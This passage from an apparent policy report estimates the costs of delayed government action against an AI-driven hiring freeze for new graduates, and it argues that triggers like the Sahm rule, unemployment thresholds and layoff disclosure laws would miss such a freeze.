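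### Which input matters most

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the cost, and the input with the widest plausible range matters most. Only the range for how long losses last comes directly from research; the other ranges are judgements.

| Input | Plausible range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates in the class | 1.9–2.1 million | 1.1 |
| Starting pay | $55,000–$65,000 | 1.2 |
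| First-year loss due to AI | 6.5%–13% | 2 |
| Share affected | 10%–30% | 3 |
| Total loss as a multiple of the first-year loss | 1.9–5.9 | 3.2 |
| Part that timely action could prevent | 2%–30% | 15 |

A year's delay would cost about $25 million with every input at its lowest value and about $9 billion with every input at its highest. The preventable part accounts for more of that range than any other input.

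Losses from a permanent AI shock could last far longer than the range assumes. If the 13% loss never faded over a 40-year career, each affected graduate would lose $312,000, nearly seven times as much as in the high case. Duration would then matter more than any other term in the formula.

### What timely action could prevent

Direct evidence on whether hiring subsidies or training reduce scarring among new graduates is scarce. Anthropic (2026) reviewed research on related measures in a policy framework for AI's effects on work, and the results are mixed:

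- **Training.** Traditional government retraining has a mixed record. Shorter courses linked to particular employers and industries have raised participants' incomes significantly.
- **Job-search help.** Career counselling and similar services have had modest positive effects on earnings. Systems that recommend vacancies to jobseekers have had modest effects on finding work.
- **Wage insurance.** This tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. In a US study, it raised employment enough to pay for itself, but studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.
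- **Tax credits for keeping staff.** Similar subsidies have preserved jobs during downturns, but they can also prop up unproductive firms.

Most of this research is about people who already had a job or had lost one. Tax credits for keeping staff might even make a hiring freeze worse, because an employer paid to keep its current workers has less reason to recruit new ones.

A hiring subsidy targets the problem directly, but it also pays for graduates whom employers would have hired anyway. Suppose the government pays $5,000 for each graduate hired into exposed work, and one in ten of those hires happens only because of the subsidy. Each additional job then costs $50,000. If a quarter of the affected graduates bear the whole loss, each of them loses about $183,000 in the high case and $58,000 in the low case. The subsidy would be well worth paying in the high case and barely worth paying in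 the low case, provided subsidised graduates don't take jobs from others.

Since Canadian graduates recovered from recessions mainly by changing employers, help with changing jobs might do more than help with getting a first one.

### A few weeks can cost a whole class

Most graduates start work in the summer, and large employers begin recruiting them the previous autumn. Suppose any help has to be in place by the start of September to affect the next summer's class. A warning in late August could help that class, but one a few weeks later, in October, would be too late. Waiting from October until the following July would do no further harm, because both dates are too late to help the class already being recruited.

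Applying that deadline to the evidence gives these dates:

| Evidence | Published | First class that help could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll records | August 2025 | 2026 |
| Employers' records in the QWI | April 2026 | 2027 |
| Household survey | November 2026 | 2028 |

A government that waited for official employment records to confirm the payroll study would have been too late to help one graduating class, and one that waited for the household survey would have been too late for two. If timely action could prevent 10% of the loss, missing two classes would cost between $1.2 billion and $3.7 billion.

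Even the August 2025 warning would have been too late without a plan ready. Before the 2008 stimulus payments, the US tax authority estimated it would need 60 days to program its systems after Congress settled the details. Preparing a programme in advance can therefore save as much time as detecting the problem sooner.

Help that arrives a year late can still prevent some of the loss. In the high case, 83% of the loss comes after the first year, compared with 46% in the low case. The last term in the formula should therefore count only the loss that timely action could prevent and late action could not.

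### Missed warnings and false alarms

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* describes the same dilemma for lawmakers, who could waste money by overreacting to fears of job losses or leave workers without support by preparing too little.

Let *p* be the probability that the harm is real, *C* the cost of a false alarm, and *L* the avoidable loss after paying for the programme. Acting gains *L* if the harm is real and wastes *C* if it is not, so it is worthwhile on average when:

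p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose a subsidy programme costs $500 million, would prevent 10% of the loss, and is a complete waste if the alarm is false. In the high case it would prevent about $1.83 billion of losses, so *L* is $1.33 billion and the threshold is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1.33), or 27%. The table compares it with a cheaper measure, a $5 million careers advice campaign that would prevent 1% of the loss:

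| | Probability needed, high case | Probability needed, low case |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million subsidy | 27% | 86% |
| $5 million advice campaign | 3% | 9% |

The campaign is worth running on weak evidence in both cases. The subsidy needs near-certainty if losses fade quickly, but not if they last.

The probability that a harm is real depends partly on how likely it seemed before the test, so a significance test alone doesn't give it. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% probability of harm and runs a test that detects real harm 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. In 100 such situations, 20 involve real harm and the test detects 16 of them, but it also raises 4 false alarms among the other 80. A positive result therefore means an 80% probability of real harm (16 out of 20).

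A negative result may not change the decision. The household survey had only a 40% chance of detecting a slowly growing gap. With a test that weak, a non-significant result lowers the probability of real harm from 20% to about 14%, which is still high enough to justify the advice campaign.

The damage from a false alarm also depends on the response. If high interest rates are the real cause of weak hiring, courses that steer graduates away from programming could do harm, but a subsidy for hiring any graduate would still help people who need it. Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) similarly argues that young graduates' job prospects have worsened whether or not AI is responsible. It also warns that years of exaggerated claims about AI job losses could make governments slower to respond if AI does reduce hiring later.

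### The Sahm rule

In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, proposed that the US government automatically send money to every adult early in a recession, without waiting for a debate. The payments would start when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rose at least 0.50 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous 12 months. If that low was 3.8%, for example, they would start at 4.3%.

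The rule averages three months of unemployment data to reduce random variation, and it measures the rise instead of the level because normal unemployment changes over time. Between 1970 and 2018, it would have triggered payments only during recessions or soon after them, on average within three months of a recession's start. Sahm also suggested a less automatic version, in which Congress would agree the size and form of the payments in advance and vote on sending them once the rule was triggered.

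The Sahm rule is less reliable when the labour force is growing quickly. A weak jobs report triggered it in August 2024, but Sahm said she was not concerned that the economy was in recession at that moment (Daniel, 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red*). Unemployment can also rise because people who weren't looking for work start to look (Marketplace, 2024, *How reliable is the Sahm Rule as a recession indicator*), as graduates do in large numbers every summer.

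Employ America's *Even if Sahm Rules Might Not Be Right This Time* points out that people usually design recession rules to avoid false alarms, so a recession can already be under way before a rule is triggered. The rules are useful for responding to a recession but not for preventing one.

The Sahm rule would almost certainly miss a graduate hiring freeze. Such a freeze might add 0.1 percentage points to the national unemployment rate, and the rule triggers only when the rate rises by 0.5 points. If the rule were applied to graduates alone, using independent monthly samples of 400 graduates in the labour force, chance alone would trigger it in more than half of all months.

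The rule could also miss a gradual rise. If unemployment rose by 0.04 points every month, it could climb 1.4 points in three years without triggering the rule, because it would be only 0.48 points above its 12-month low. Unemployment among recent graduates rose only slightly faster, by 1.6 points over three years according to SIEPR.

### What a rule for graduates would need

Dynan and Elmendorf (2025), in *Automatic Stabilizers*, list what a trigger for automatic support has to settle, including how fast it works, when support starts and ends, and whether the data are available. A rule for graduates would need to adapt each of these to a slow hiring freeze:

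- **Measure.** It should track the number of young people hired into exposed work, or their employment, because a hiring rate can recover while hiring stays low. It should compare each month with the same month in earlier years to remove the summer peak.
- **Period.** A 12-month comparison is too short. At its average pace since November 2022, the payroll gap widens by about 5 points a year and 11 points over two years. The payroll data can usually reveal a gap of about 10 points, so two years is roughly the shortest useful period.
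- **Confirmation.** Payroll records alone could trigger cheap measures, while expensive ones could wait for government employment records to agree.
- **End.** Support should stop when hiring returns to a level fixed in advance. Otherwise, a lasting freeze would eventually become the new normal and support would end while graduates were still struggling.
- **Deadline.** The office responsible should publish its decision by early summer, so that employers can take it into account before autumn recruitment.

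Researchers would also need to test the rule on past data. The gap Meng and Chen measured was about as large after the 2001 and 2008–2009 recessions as it is now, so a rule based on it would probably have been triggered both times. Being triggered by a recession would be acceptable for support open to all graduates, but not for measures that make sense only if AI is the cause.

### Proposed triggers would miss a graduate freeze

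Lawmakers, campaign groups and AI companies proposed several kinds of automatic support in 2025 and 2026. Most rely on national unemployment or layoffs.

In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill that would allow unemployment benefits to last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a US think tank, would expand support when layoffs spike. Anthropic's framework has three tiers of policy, for unemployment at about 5%, at about 10%, and above historical peaks. The second tier includes payments to new entrants who still can't find work after a documented search. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* would expand cash, training and wage insurance once disruption from AI passed set thresholds, but it gives no figures.

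| Proposal | What triggers support | Would a graduate hiring freeze trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wyden's bill | Unemployment of 8.5% | No, the rate was 4.0% in November 2026 |
| Third Way | A spike in layoffs | No, a freeze doesn't increase layoffs |
| Anthropic's second tier | Unemployment of about 10% | No |
| OpenAI | AI disruption above a threshold | Depends on the measure chosen |

Anthropic also recommends watching participation, underemployment and wages, and setting up a small government unit to identify early signals that should prompt a response. But its main trigger is still the unemployment rate.

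A bill described by the Office of Senator Bennet (2025) would create a permanent Jobseeker Allowance for people whom unemployment insurance doesn't cover, including new entrants to the labour force. A graduate without work could claim it whether or not statisticians had confirmed a freeze. NELP's *Why Today’s Graduates Need a Jobseekers’ Allowance* argues that graduates need this support while they look for a good job. However, the allowance would do little for someone who had already settled for a job in a café.

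### Dashboards and disclosure laws

California launched its monthly tracker of benefit claims in June 2026. *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026) calls it an early warning system, but the tracker can warn only of layoffs.

New disclosure laws mostly cover layoffs too. They build on WARN laws, which require employers to give advance notice of large job cuts. New York has asked employers since 2025 whether AI contributed to the cuts, but a year later none had said it did (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Connecticut's version took effect in October 2026. Nationally, employers cited AI for 142,393 announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, about 21% of the total. Employers seem more willing to blame AI in public announcements than on an official form.

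California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a similar law, SB 951, on 30 September 2026. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* explains that it adds disclosures about AI to notices of mass layoffs, relocations and terminations, without changing which employers must give notice. The law takes effect in July 2027. The state will also publish quarterly summaries and study AI's effect on hiring. A version of the bill on CalMatters set a January 2028 deadline for that study.

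According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of the law would also have required employers to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. This requirement, the part that addressed hiring freezes most directly, does not appear in Littler's or Giella's accounts of the signed law.

New York's legislature has passed a bill that would require companies with more than 50 employees to report annually on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In August, supporters were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Annual reports would be too slow to warn the next graduating class, but they could help show whether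 AI caused a fall in hiring that faster data had already detected.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies and federal agencies to report layoffs related to AI. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and it would be even harder to tell whether AI was the reason an employer never advertised a job. Employers could much more easily report how many entry-level workers they hired in each occupation every quarter. Those numbers wouldn't depend on employers' explanations, though they also wouldn't show why hiring had changed.
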